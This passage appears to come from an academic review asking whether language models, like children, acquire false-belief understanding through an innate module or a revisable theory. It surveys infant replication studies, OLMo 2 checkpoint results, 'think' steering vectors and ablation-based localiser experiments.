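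Poulin-Dubois, Rakoczy and colleagues point out in *Do infants understand false beliefs?* that Baillargeon and her former students had produced 11 of the 15 publications that used looking times to study false belief. Independent replication attempts had mostly found no effect. Baillargeon and two colleagues blamed changes to the opening trials, which they said kept infants from working out what the actor wanted. Poulin-Dubois and colleagues answer that some successful studies had made similar changes. They also describe an experiment in which infants showed the same looking pattern when a toy crane replaced the actor. Unless infants attribute beliefs to cranes, they can show this pattern without attributing beliefs.

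The average of published and unpublished results is more favourable. Across 56 false-belief conditions with 1,469 children under 2, correct performance was about 1.76 times as likely as incorrect performance. But the effect has shrunk over the years, and there are signs that small effects went unpublished, so the average probably overstates what infants can do.

Another method records where toddlers look just before someone acts. Victoria Southgate and two colleagues reported in 2007 that 25-month-olds looked to where a mistaken person was about to search. *The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity* (Schuwerk, Priewasser and colleagues, 2018) reports two failures to reproduce this, one with 48 toddlers and one with 78. Southgate and another of the original researchers then joined a new attempt with 160 toddlers, reported in *A two-lab direct replication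 attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)* (Kampis, Kármán and colleagues, 2021). Only about half of the toddlers looked to the right place even when nobody had a false belief, so the method could not show whether toddlers understand beliefs.

The largest study so far, *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues, 2025), brought together researchers from both sides, including Baillargeon. Their consortium, ManyBabies, tested 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months and 703 adults. In the cartoon they watched, a bear chases another character through a forked tunnel. The other character hides in a box by one exit, then moves to a box by the other. The bear either sees all this or is away during the move. The study measured which exit viewers looked at while the bear was inside the tunnel. When the bear misses the move, it has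 never seen the first hiding place, so the study tests understanding of ignorance, not false belief.

Adults looked to the correct exit when the bear knew where the other character was, and showed no preference when the bear did not know. The toddlers looked towards the real hiding place in both cases. Zimmer, who worked on the project, reports in a doctoral dissertation that the toddlers did so more when the bear was ignorant, the opposite of the prediction. One possible reason is that the bear moved back and forth more when it was following the chase, which may have made the scene harder to understand.

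Powell and colleagues found that 2-year-olds could tell knowledge from ignorance when they had a reason to help someone, so this does not show that toddlers lack the ability. McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, point out that testing more babies makes an average more precise but does not reveal whether a long look means surprise, interest or confusion. The evidence from the standard false-belief task is much stronger. According to *Actions do not speak louder than words*, its results replicate well, and children start to pass superficially different versions of it at around the same age.

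Strong infant results wouldn't settle where the concept of belief comes from, because a 15-month-old has already had 15 months to watch people. Weak results wouldn't refute Leslie either, since he can argue that the mechanism matures later or that the task demands too much of infants. But modularists can no longer treat infants' understanding of false belief as established when they explain how siblings, conversation and lessons affect older children. The ManyBabies researchers plan to test first whether their method can detect false-belief reasoning in adults, and have postponed the same test with toddlers.

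## What each account predicts for a language model

Researchers can examine a language model before it is trained on any text, whereas psychologists cannot observe a child's understanding of minds before experience has affected it. Applying the accounts to models still takes some interpretation, because Leslie, Gopnik and the others wrote about children. Treating one stage of training as a model's endowment has precedents, but the table of predictions and the two measures below are new, and a defender of one of the accounts might derive different ones.

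### What a model starts with

Training usually starts from random weights (McCoy and Griffiths, 2023, *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*). At that point a model gives every token roughly the same probability, so after "Ed thinks the keys are in the", "banana" is about as likely as "hall" or "study".

A modularist could reply that a child's module may also appear late, because genes can hold the instructions for something that matures only at age 2. In a model, such instructions would have to be in the training program or in the architecture, the plan of calculations that the weights fill in. Nearly all current language models use an architecture called the transformer, which combines information from different words mainly through a mechanism called attention. According to *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024), training, not the designer,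 determines what kinds of information attention uses. So a standard model that starts from random weights cannot have a strictly innate module for minds, with or without parameters. Linguists already have a similar debate about whether models that learn syntax without built-in syntactic knowledge should affect theories of how children learn it. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes this question as controversial.

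Like every learner, a model with random weights has inductive biases, which make it generalise in some ways more readily than in others. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) argues that the biases of large neural networks look more like soft Bayesian priors than like hard limits on what they can learn. In one set of experiments it cites, models learned English more easily than any of the artificial "impossible" languages that researchers tried, but this doesn't show that models can't learn those languages.

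Some invented numbers show why the difference matters. Suppose a learner gives some unfamiliar idea about minds a probability of one in a million, and then sees events that are each 9 times as likely if the idea is true. By Bayes' rule, its odds after *n* events are:

9ⁿ to 999,999

A module that excludes an idea is like a learner that gives it a starting probability of exactly 0, which no number of events will raise. A theory-theorist expects the starting probability to be low but above 0. Such a learner can still give the idea a probability below 0.1% after three events, then reach 35% after six and 83% after seven. Training does not follow Bayes' rule exactly, but an experiment that stopped after three events could easily mistake a learner that started with a low probability for one that started at 0.

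### The end of pretraining as a second starting point

One can also treat the pretrained model as the endowment and any later training as experience. *Injecting structural hints* (2023) did something similar with language. The researchers first trained each model, which was the size of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on an artificial language with a single structural principle. They then trained the models on a limited amount of English, Japanese or Basque and compared how well each principle had prepared them. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) adds that pretraining can give networks biases, such as a readiness to learn from a few examples, that until recently seemed to require explicit symbolic machinery.

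Some evidence supports drawing the line at the end of pretraining. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, ranked neurons by how much they contributed at successive checkpoints of three families of open models (OLMoE, OpenMoE and Instella). The median correlations between rankings at neighbouring checkpoints were between 0.84 and 0.94 in pretraining and above 0.99 in post-training. The line is still mostly a convenience, because a model can keep nearly the same ranking of neurons and yet answer questions about beliefs differently.

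McCoy and Griffiths consider models pretrained on large amounts of natural language unrealistic stand-ins for a newborn, since nobody is born knowing a particular language. To give a network a prior without teaching it a language, they had it practise learning many small artificial languages and adjusted its starting weights so that it would learn the next one faster. It then needed roughly a tenth as many examples as an ordinary network. Ordinary pretraining is a form of learning, so if a pretrained model's understanding of minds resists revision, it is fixed after pretraining but isn't innate.

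### Attention does not encapsulate anything

Encapsulation is the feature that Fodor considered most important, and a transformer has no built-in version of it for particular subjects. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe how information travels through one. The model keeps a list of numbers, a vector, for each token in the text, and updates it in a series of layers. A layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part, and each adds its result to the vector:

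new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output

Attention moves information between tokens. Each layer has several attention heads. Each head gives the earlier tokens weights that add up to 1, then combines information from those tokens according to their weights. When the text has reached "Maxi will look in the", one head might draw mostly on "blue cupboard" and another on a sentence about the hot weather. The model cannot draw on later text, whether or not the text is about beliefs.

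A fact about the weather is therefore available wherever the model works out what Maxi believes, but the weights determine whether the model uses it. An attention head works with a small part of each vector, often 64 or 128 numbers, and different heads can write to separate parts without affecting each other. Components also compete for space in the vector, since halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the earlier layers have about 100 times as many neurons as the vector has numbers. Training could so produce learned encapsulation, in which the part of the model that tracks beliefs reads only a few kinds of information. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, make the same distinction between modularity that engineers build in and modularity that emerges from training.

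We can test for learned encapsulation with a story. Currie and Sterelny, quoted by Chandra and colleagues, point out that detective stories rely on readers using improbable, distant facts to decide whom to believe. The story about Ed's keys could mention early on that Seana always texts him when she moves something. If a model still predicts that he will look in the hall, its belief tracking may be encapsulated, or it may just have failed to retrieve the fact from a long text, so we should also ask it whether Seana texted him. A model that predicts correctly could still have a module, because a module with Carruthers's wide-scope encapsulation could look up the fact.

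### Why "experts" are not modules

In many recent models, each layer has several feed-forward networks to choose from instead of one. Engineers call these networks experts and the design a mixture of experts, which makes it sound as if one of them could be the theory-of-mind module. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, explain the design. For each token, a small router scores all the experts in the layer, keeps the few with the highest scores and adds up their outputs. If it sends a token with vector *x* to experts 3 and 7, the result is:

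output = g₃ × E₃(x) + g₇ × E₇(x)

where *g* is the weight that the router gives each expert. Engineers adopted the design mainly for efficiency, since a token may need only 2 to 15% of the model's weights.

The router chooses experts separately for every token at every layer, so one sentence about Maxi passes through many experts. They all read from and add to the same vectors, and attention mixes those vectors before the next layer, so no expert is encapsulated. Training also usually penalises a model for overusing some experts. When a batch of training text covers few subjects, the penalty can push tokens about the same subject towards different experts.

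In practice, experts don't seem to be divided much by subject either. For each expert in gpt-oss-20b and OLMoE-1B-7B, Lasy and colleagues took the 20 text features that best predicted when the router would choose it, and grouped them by meaning. The features fell into about 11 groups on average, compared with one for an expert dedicated to a single subject and about 17 for random features. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) reports that experts in the late layers of OLMoE-1B-7B do narrow jobs, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language. In six models, Zhou and colleagues did find neurons that specialise in subjects such as mathematics or medicine. Each subject's neurons were concentrated in some experts, but those experts also held neurons for other subjects. It therefore makes sense to look for a module for minds in groups of neurons, whichever experts contain them.

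### Five hypotheses

Four of the hypotheses come from the debate about children. The fifth is that a model has no general understanding of belief, only a collection of unrelated shortcuts that give the right answers. Suppose that in stories about rooms, a model picks the first place mentioned, while in stories about cupboards, it assumes that anyone who has left is mistaken. It could pass every ordinary false-belief story of both kinds. Changing the order in which the places are mentioned would change only its answers to the room stories, and it would get the cupboard stories wrong if the character saw the object being moved before leaving.

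The table treats the pretrained model as the endowment, except where it mentions pretraining.

| Hypothesis | Stability across stories and wordings | Specificity to minds | Revision by further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed module | High, with similar errors everywhere | High | Scores may rise, but the basic principles stay the same |
| Parameterised module | High under any one setting | High | Switches among a few possible settings |
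| Acquired module | Rises during pretraining | Rises during pretraining | Easy at early checkpoints, hard at late ones |
| Revisable theory | High, except during a revision | Anything from low to high | Follows the evidence and spreads to related tasks |
| Unrelated shortcuts | Low | Low overall, though one shortcut may look specific | Mostly limited to stories like the trained ones |

A model may have the competence and still fail some stories because they are long or the question is oddly worded, so low scores on those stories do not show that its understanding is unstable. The kind of error is more informative. On Leslie's account, mistakes about false beliefs should favour the object's real location in every format, whereas a model that relies on shortcuts should make different mistakes depending on which cue it uses. A large enough collection of shortcuts could still pass any fixed set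 of stories, as Hu and colleagues' stored table of products could pass any fixed set of multiplications, so researchers have to keep writing new stories.

Theory-theory makes no firm prediction about specificity. It holds that children use general abilities to learn about minds, but the theory they form is still about minds and could have its own neurons. High specificity would therefore be compatible with either account, but low specificity would be evidence against a module.

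The rows for fixed and acquired modules also overlap. Since a standard model can't have an innate module, any fixed module must have formed during pretraining. The acquired-module hypothesis adds a claim about how that happened, which researchers could test by giving an early and a late checkpoint the same further training. If only the late checkpoint resists new evidence about minds, its understanding of them may have become fixed. Researchers would also have to rule out that it resists new evidence on every subject.

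For a parameterised module, someone again has to list the possible settings in advance. Suppose there are two, one that treats beliefs as always matching reality and one that treats them as depending on what a person has seen. Training stories in which people always know where their own belongings are, but don't always know where other people's are, would fit neither setting. A model that learned this rule and applied it to new kinds of story would refute the proposal that these are the only two settings.

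### Selectivity

Researchers can test specificity by ablation, which means switching off chosen neurons and seeing which abilities suffer. If the model loses *b* points on belief tasks and *c* points on comparison tasks, its selectivity is:

selectivity = (b − c) / (b + c)

Suppose an ablation lowers scores by 12 points on belief tasks and 3 points on arithmetic. The selectivity is (12 − 3) / (12 + 3) = 0.6. It would be 1 if only the belief scores fell and 0 if both fell equally.

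The result depends heavily on the comparison task. If the same ablation lowers the score on questions about outdated photographs by 10 points, the selectivity against photographs is only 2/22, or 0.09. The neurons would then be specific to something like outdated records, and arithmetic would have been too easy a comparison. Researchers should also report the losses themselves, because losses of 0.4 and 0.1 points also give a selectivity of 0.6. On a two-choice test, a 12-point loss removes all of the model's above-chance performance if it started at 62%, but only about a quarter if it started at 95%.

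High selectivity on a single task could also come from one shortcut. Han and colleagues avoid relying on a single task by finding the neurons that matter most for one task and then measuring the damage to performance on other tasks of the same and different kinds. If the model uses one concept of belief for both stories about moved objects and the Smarties task, neurons found with the stories should also matter for the Smarties task.

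Even a double dissociation, the pattern that Leslie and Thaiss relied on, does not prove that there are separate modules. In *Double dissociation without modularity* (1995), David Plaut trained a neural network to get from written words to their meanings. *Commentary on Thomas* explains that concrete words had more features of meaning than abstract ones and made better use of the network's feedback connections. Damage to these connections mainly hurt concrete words, and damage to the forward connections mainly hurt abstract words, although neither kind of word had its own module. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* describes a network with only one mechanism in which apparent double dissociations were the extremes of ordinary variation. Someone who tries hundreds of ablations and reports the two most striking could easily find such a pattern, so the effect should be repeated on new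 stories.

### The transfer ratio

A second measure compares how much training helps on other tasks with how much it helps on the trained ones:

transfer ratio = gain on untrained tasks / gain on trained tasks

If a model gains 40 points on the trained tasks and 2 on the untrained ones (again invented numbers), the ratio is 2/40, or 0.05. A ratio of 1 would mean the model improved equally on both.

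In Slaughter and Gopnik's experiment with preschoolers, the control group practised number problems. An experiment on a language model needs a similar control, because training on any set of questions may teach the model how to answer questions. If training on arithmetic in the same format also raises its belief scores by 2 points, the whole gain in the example could come from the format. The untrained tasks also need to leave room for improvement, since a model that already gets 98% of them right can gain at most 2 points, however general its learning is.

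A low ratio fits shortcuts, but it also fits a fixed module if training has only taught the model to handle one type of question. A high ratio fits a revisable theory, but a parameterised module that switches settings would also change its answers on many tasks at once. A fixed module could produce a high ratio as well if the training improved something like Leslie's selection processing, which many tasks need. The two measures therefore leave different pairs of hypotheses unresolved:

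| Pair | Does selectivity separate them? | Does the transfer ratio separate them? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed and parameterised module | No | Only if the training favours another setting |
| Fixed and acquired module | Not at a late checkpoint | Not at a late checkpoint |
| Fixed module and revisable theory | Not if the theory has its own neurons | Only if the training supports a different psychology |
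| Parameterised module and revisable theory | Not if the theory has its own neurons | Only if the training supports an idea outside the listed settings |
| Acquired module and revisable theory | Not if the theory has its own neurons | Only at a late checkpoint, with evidence for a different psychology |
| Fixed module and shortcuts | Only with a second kind of belief task | Not if both give a low ratio |
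| Revisable theory and shortcuts | Not if both give a low value | Yes, if the untrained tasks look different enough |

A single model with a selectivity of 0.6 and a transfer ratio of 0.05 could have a fixed module, an acquired module that has closed, or a shortcut for the one type of story used in both experiments. If ablating the same neurons also lowered its score on the Smarties task by 11 points, a shortcut that works only for moved objects would no longer be a good explanation.

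## How belief tracking develops during pretraining

If a language model understands beliefs, it learned to do so during training, so its checkpoints can show which abilities appear first and how suddenly the others follow. Two studies from 2026 tested checkpoints of OLMo 2 on the same 192 stories about moved objects, and a third tested 41 finished models on them. All the models are open-weight and have at most 72 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Developers of the strongest models do not publish checkpoints.

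### Grammar first, beliefs much later

Kouwenhoven and colleagues measured grammar with BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks". A model gets a pair right if it assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability. OLMo 2 passed 80% accuracy almost at the start of training, but it did no better than chance on the false-belief task until it had processed 12.5% of its data.

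Kouwenhoven and colleagues say that grammar took 0.05% of the data and false beliefs took 12.5%, or about 25 times as long, but the ratio of those percentages is 250. Their appendix shows that the 7B model (7 billion weights) needed at most 25 billion tokens to learn grammar and at least 300 billion to stay above chance on false-belief stories. Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026) report in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* that this model processed 3.9 trillion tokens in the main stage of pretraining. Since 25 billion is about 0.6% of that, "0.05%" is probably a misprint for 0.5%. The ratio would then be between 12 and 25.

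*Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* (Trott, Jones and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the 192 stories, cites estimates that children hear between 30 and 110 million words by the age of 10. Even at 300 billion tokens, the model needed thousands of times as much language. But children also watch people and talk to them, so the comparison doesn't show how much evidence about minds the children and the model each had.

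The model's grammar scores then stayed steady, while its scores on the stories rose and fell. Kouwenhoven and colleagues take this as a hint that different things drive the two abilities. But the tests may explain part of the contrast. The grammar score is an average over 6,700 sentence pairs, while the stories come from only 12 scenarios, and the model's answer changes whenever the other location becomes even slightly more probable.

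### Size and data together

Rivière and colleagues compared three sizes of OLMo 2 with Pythia, an older family of open models. The Pythia models were pretrained on only 299 billion tokens and performed at chance at every size up to 12 billion weights. The smallest OLMo 2 model, with 1 billion weights, also stayed at chance, even though it was trained on 4 trillion tokens. Only the 7B and 13B OLMo 2 models improved, mostly late in the main stage of pretraining. So doing well on this test requires both a large enough model and a lot of text.

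The two families also differ in their training texts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the amount of data. But Pythia's training stopped at almost exactly the point after which Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that OLMo 2 7B stayed above chance. The larger Pythia models might also have improved with more training.

A different test puts the minimum size in a similar range. In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) told models that Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees Anna but not Ben. The models then had to complete "Carol thinks the cup is". Three models with about 3 billion weights were unreliable or favoured whichever colour the text mentioned last. Three 7B models answered correctly regardless of which colour came last, and the larger commercial models GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 made no errors.

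### The effect of "thinks"

The correct location is the same whether a story ends with where Ed "thinks" his keys are or with where he "goes to get" them. These are the scores that Kouwenhoven and colleagues found at the last checkpoint of pretraining:

| Story and last sentence | 1B | 7B | 13B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False belief, "goes to get" | 25.0% | 4.2% | 54.2% | 83.3% |
| False belief, "thinks" | 29.2% | 56.2% | 93.8% | 97.9% |
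| True belief, "goes to get" | 77.1% | 100% | 89.6% | 75.0% |
| True belief, "thinks" | 75.0% | 68.8% | 18.8% | 35.4% |

When a story ends in "thinks", the 13B model usually names the object's first location, whether or not Ed saw the move. It does so in 94% of the stories where Ed missed the move and in 81% (39 of 48) of those where he saw it, even though that answer is then wrong. Someone who tested the model only on false-belief stories with this wording would therefore conclude that it had almost mastered the task.

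The difference between these two figures roughly measures how much the model uses what Ed saw. A model that didn't use it would score 0, and a perfect one would score 100.

| Extra choices of the first location when Ed missed the move | 1B | 7B | 13B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Goes to get" | 2 points | 4 points | 44 points | 58 points |
| "Thinks" | 4 points | 25 points | 13 points | 33 points |

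The two larger models respond to what Ed saw, and more so when the last sentence doesn't mention thinking. The 7B model shows the opposite pattern. After "goes to get", it nearly always predicts that Ed will go where the keys really are, a mistake typical of 3-year-olds.

The effect of the verb extends beyond OLMo 2. Across 17 models from six families, "thinks" improved performance on false-belief stories and worsened it on true-belief ones. Larger models did better on false-belief stories but worse on true-belief ones.

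### Why "thinks" suggests a mistake

The likely explanation is how English speakers use "knows" and "thinks". A speaker who knows that Bo went to the store would normally say "Alex knows that Bo went to the store". If the speaker says "Alex thinks that Bo went to the store", a listener may suspect that Bo didn't go. Linguists call this weak suggestion an anti-presupposition. A model trained on billions of sentences could learn that what someone "thinks" often differs from the facts, and apply this even when the person in the story clearly saw everything.

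*Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) compared the 41 models with 613 people, who each completed one of the stories. People also chose the first location more often after "thinks", and the size of their effect was almost exactly in the middle of the models'.

What the character had seen affected people's answers much more than any model's. Only 14 of the 41 models responded to it reliably, and their average accuracy was 56.4%. The best, versions of OLMo 2 13B, reached 74.5%, while people reached 82.7% across true-belief and false-belief stories together. On average, a model with ten times as many weights scored about 8 points higher. Whether the character saw the move still helped predict people's answers after Trott and colleagues accounted for a model's probabilities. They conclude that the statistics of language could explain the effect of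 "thinks" on people, but not all of people's sensitivity to what others know.

The human score depends on whom the researchers counted. Accuracy was only 55.8% across all 1,156 people in the original experiment, but 513 of them failed a question about where the object was at the start or the end. Most of the wrong answers to these questions named neither location, so many of these people probably hadn't read the story. Excluding all 513 was reasonable, but it also removed anyone who had tried and misunderstood, whereas the models' scores include every story.

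The models' scores also vary between studies. The four figures for the 13B model in the first table average 64%, ten points below its score in the 41-model study, which used the finished model and calculated word probabilities slightly differently. In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave 54 open-weight models a different set of stories and let them answer freely. Those models did better on true beliefs, averaging 89.2%, than on false ones, where they averaged 77.2%. The larger OLMo 2 models' lower scores on true beliefs than on false ones therefore seem to depend partly on the stories in their test and the unfinished sentences that end them.

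### Steering a model with a "think" direction

Kouwenhoven and colleagues also tested whether something inside a model causes the effect of "thinks". They used OLMo 2 7B Instruct, a post-trained version of the 7B model. For each pair of stories that differed only in the last sentence, they recorded the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) at the final token. They then took the difference:

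think vector = activations after "thinks" − activations after "goes to get"

While the model processed a new story, they added this vector to its activations or subtracted it. They always calculated the vector from the other 11 scenarios, so it could not carry information about the story they were testing. The intervention worked best in layers 10 to 12:

| Story and last sentence | Adding the vector | Subtracting the vector |
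|---|---|---|
| False belief, "goes to get" | More accurate | Less accurate |
| False belief, "thinks" | Less accurate | Less accurate |
| True belief, "goes to get" | Less accurate | More accurate |
| True belief, "thinks" | Little change | More accurate |

In most rows, adding the vector moved the answers towards the first location and subtracting it moved them away, as the wording itself does. If the intervention had only damaged the model, accuracy would have fallen in both columns. The second row is an exception to this pattern. Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that adding more of the vector was disruptive there because the sentence already contained "thinks" and accuracy was near its maximum.

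The experiment is good evidence that this direction influences the answers, but "think vector" may be too specific a name. The vector captures all the differences between the two endings, one of which describes a state of mind and finishes with "in the", while the other describes an action and finishes with "from the". Kouwenhoven and colleagues propose trying other verbs, such as "believe" and "assume". "Knows" would be a useful contrast, since it should push the model towards the object's real location if the anti-presupposition account is right.

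The vector could also be part of a legitimate mechanism. Steele and colleagues found that the wording of a question can make a model switch between reporting a character's belief and reporting reality. Such a switch would explain why "thinks" helps with false beliefs, but it would not explain the harm to true beliefs. When Ed's belief is true, it matches reality, so switching between them should not change the answer.

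### What the 13B model knows about the scene

To predict where David will look for the wine, a reader must know where he put it and where Marta moved it. Rivière and colleagues tested whether models learn such facts before they learn about beliefs. They replaced the last sentence of each story with one of four others, such as "At the end of the story, the shovel was in the" or "The person who moved the shovel to the van was".

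In the 13B model, knowledge of the scene generally improved earlier than performance on the false-belief task and ended up better. The model learned where the object was at the start and at the end, and who had moved it. But it did not learn who had put the object in its first location, and throughout pretraining it tended to name the person who later moved it. Rivière and colleagues reworded the questions to make them more alike and got the same result.

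This gap is odd, because the model best predicts the beliefs of the person who first put the object down. David might be wrong about the wine because he left it in the garage and Marta moved it while he was out. A model that reasoned this way would need to track who left the wine and who moved it.

Rivière and colleagues then asked about Marta's own belief. She moves the wine to the fridge herself, so "Marta thinks the wine is in the" should always end with "fridge". The 13B model gave "garage" the higher probability. It was also more likely to get Marta's belief wrong in stories where David had missed the move, although his ignorance has no bearing on what she knows. In their statistical analysis, the verb had more than twice the effect of David's ignorance.

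The model could identify Marta as the person who had moved the object, so it had not simply lost track of her role. It seems to represent that someone is mistaken without reliably linking the mistake to the right person.

### A theory under construction

These abilities appear in an order that fits theory-theory: grammar first, then the facts of the scene, then beliefs. Averaged over the checkpoints that Rivière and colleagues tested, the 13B model was right on only 29.5% of the false-belief stories that didn't mention thinking, but on 78.1% of the matching true-belief stories. So for much of its training, the model predicted that people would go where the object actually was. Goodman and colleagues' copy theory makes the same prediction, and a learner can reasonably keep that theory through many failed predictions.

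Almost any account predicts that a model learns grammar and simple facts before beliefs. A model that can't follow the sentences in a story or remember where the keys were can't work out where a character expects them to be. Leslie's mechanism also attributes beliefs that match reality by default.

The order in which a model learns about *different* mental states would be more informative. Children attribute desires well before beliefs, and Chandra and colleagues discuss an argument that knowledge is a more basic concept than belief. It is puzzling that children understand desires so early, since a desire, like a false belief, can concern something that isn't the case. None of the three studies tested desires, and their stories vary what a character knows only to ask about beliefs. Researchers could give Wellman and Liu's five tasks to the same checkpoints and see whether the models learn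 to pass them in the American order, the Chinese order or neither.

The errors about Marta are harder to reconcile with a finished theory. If a model has learned that what a person sees determines what *that person* believes, David's absence shouldn't affect its answer about Marta. Still, a learner who has only just discovered false beliefs might attribute them too often for a while, much as children who used to say "went" start saying "goed" once they learn the rule for the past tense. If so, more training or a larger model should bring the true-belief scores back up. The 32B model did better than the 13B one on true beliefs after "thinks", but its score of 35.4% was still below chance.

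### A performance limit that training removes

A late onset could also mean that the model understood beliefs earlier but something else kept it from showing this. Defenders of a module make the same argument about 3-year-olds. A standard language model has no inherited timetable for maturing, so training itself would have to remove the obstacle.

Near the end of pretraining, the 13B model suddenly got better at false beliefs after "goes to get" and worse at true beliefs after "thinks". A single change could produce both effects. The table below uses invented numbers for how strongly a model favours the object's first location. The model names the first location when the number is positive and the second when it is negative.

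| Story and last sentence | Before | After adding 2 |
|---|---|---|
| False belief, "thinks" | +1 (right) | +3 (right) |
| False belief, "goes to get" | −1 (wrong) | +1 (right) |
| True belief, "thinks" | −1 (right) | +1 (wrong) |
| True belief, "goes to get" | −3 (right) | −1 (right) |

The gap between false-belief and true-belief stories is 2 in both columns, so this model has learned nothing new about beliefs. It has only become more likely to name the first location. If a real model changed like this, it would have been sensitive to what characters see all along, but a bias toward naming the object's real location would have hidden that sensitivity. Researchers could check for this by tracking the gap during training instead of the number of correct answers.

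A comparison with children counts against this reading. When Leslie and Surian asked where Sally would look *first*, many more children passed the false-belief task, and most also passed the true-belief control. The word "thinks" raised the 13B model's score on false beliefs from 54% to 94% but lowered its score on true beliefs from 90% to 19%.

Activations in other models also suggest that problems with belief tracking arise before the model answers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a study of Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B in which researchers could read both the facts of a story and a character's belief from the models' activations. When the researchers changed the prompt, the models' representation of the facts stayed fairly stable, but their representation of the belief shifted, even with changes that should not have mattered.

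### A learned shortcut

A model might simply have learned to give the first location after the word "thinks". This would explain why the 13B model does so well on false beliefs with this wording and so badly on true ones, and why it is wrong about Marta. Kouwenhoven and colleagues searched OLMo 2's training data and found no copies of the 192 stories. The data could still contain many stories like the one about Sally and Anne, in which the person who "thinks" something is usually mistaken. The researchers suggest pretraining a model on text without such stories to see whether the effect disappears.

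But the shortcut can't explain the results on stories without "thinks", where the 13B and 32B models chose the first location 44 and 58 points more often if the character had missed the move. The models also don't seem to treat anyone who has left the room as mistaken, as Fabricius believes young children do. In the true-belief stories, the character watches the move and then leaves, yet the 13B model answered 90% of these stories correctly after "goes to get". It may be relying on another cue, such as the word "watches", which appears only when the character sees the move.

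Children also have trouble with true beliefs, which may be because the question is odd and, like the word "thinks", suggests a mistake. When Schidelko and Rakoczy added a second character who *was* mistaken, the question became less odd and the children did well. The stories about Marta and David have the same structure when David misses the move, because he is mistaken and Marta is not. The 13B model did worse on Marta's belief in those stories, so the oddness of the question can't fully explain its errors.

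## Whether the machinery inside a model is specific to minds

Researchers record a model's activations and interfere with them to learn which parts of the model produce its answers and what else those parts do, which cannot be learned from whether the answers are right or wrong. Both methods are much easier to use on a program than on a brain.

Such experiments can test whether theory of mind is localised, domain-specific or encapsulated. It is localised if it depends mostly on a small share of the model's units, domain-specific if those units matter for reasoning about minds but for little else, and encapsulated if only a few kinds of information can influence it. A small group of units that handled both beliefs and arithmetic would be localised but not domain-specific. If the group handled only beliefs but could use anything in the text, it would be domain-specific but not encapsulated.

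### Running a brain-imaging test on a language model

Neuroscientists find the brain areas that support an ability with a localiser, a pair of matched stimulus sets of which only one calls for the ability. For theory of mind, people in a scanner read false-belief stories and false-photograph stories, and the researchers look for areas that respond more strongly to the beliefs. Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, describe how to do the same with a language model:

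1. Run ten false-belief and ten false-photograph stories through the model and record how active each unit is, averaged over the story. A unit here is one of the numbers in the vector that a layer passes on to the next.
2. Work out for each unit how reliably it responds more to the belief stories.
3. Rank the units and choose the top 1%.
4. Set the chosen units to zero (ablation) and give the model new questions about beliefs.
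5. Do the same with an equal number of random units. If the chosen units matter for beliefs in particular, losing them should do more damage.

The score in the second step is the statistic from Welch's t-test:

t = (mean on belief stories − mean on photograph stories) / √(s₁²/10 + s₂²/10)

where *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the standard deviations within the two sets. Suppose that a unit averages 0.8 on the belief stories and 0.5 on the photograph stories, with a standard deviation of 0.3 in both. Its *t* is 0.3/0.134, or about 2.2. If its activity varied more from story to story, the same difference would give a lower *t*.

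Taking the top 1% of units always selects some, even in a model with no units for beliefs. Llama-3.1-70B, one of the models in the experiment, has about 655,000 units, so its top 1% contains about 6,550. With ten stories in each set, roughly 1% of units would reach a *t* of 2.55 by chance. The photograph stories also contain no people, so a unit could score highly because it responds to people rather than beliefs. The ranking therefore only identifies candidates, and ablation is needed to test whether they matter.

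### Arithmetic units and belief tasks

Badr AlKhamissi and three colleagues introduced this method for language models in *The LLM Language Network*. Their language localiser found units whose removal badly impaired the models on language tasks. They also tried localisers for theory of mind and arithmetic, but Han and colleagues describe the results for reasoning as mixed.

Jamaa and colleagues followed this up with 11 language models and 5 vision-language models, which also take in images. The models had between 3 and 90 billion weights. The belief questions were all text, and only the 11 language models answered them. The questions came from three collections: short stories like Sally and Anne's, longer stories, and conversations that people join and leave. Ablating the theory-of-mind units did not damage performance significantly more than ablating random units on any of the three collections.

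The researchers also looked for units that respond more to hard sums, with numbers from 100 to 200, than to easy ones, with numbers up to 20. Ablating these arithmetic units lowered the belief scores more than ablating the theory-of-mind units did, on all three collections. Leslie's account allows for some drop from ablating arithmetic units, since selection processing may not be specific to minds. But on his account, losing the units that represent beliefs should lower the scores too.

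The comparison was slightly uneven because the arithmetic localiser had 100 problems in each set and the theory-of-mind localiser had only ten stories, which made the arithmetic ranking less noisy. Zeroing a unit in the vector is also crude, because it erases everything the earlier layers have added at that position, on any subject.

As a second control, Jamaa and colleagues ablated the 1% of units with the lowest *t*, which they treat as the least involved in the task, and were surprised that this hurt performance as well. But a unit with a strongly negative *t* responds more to photographs than to beliefs, and might well help the model follow a story. The random units are the better control, and ablating the theory-of-mind units hurt performance no more than ablating those.

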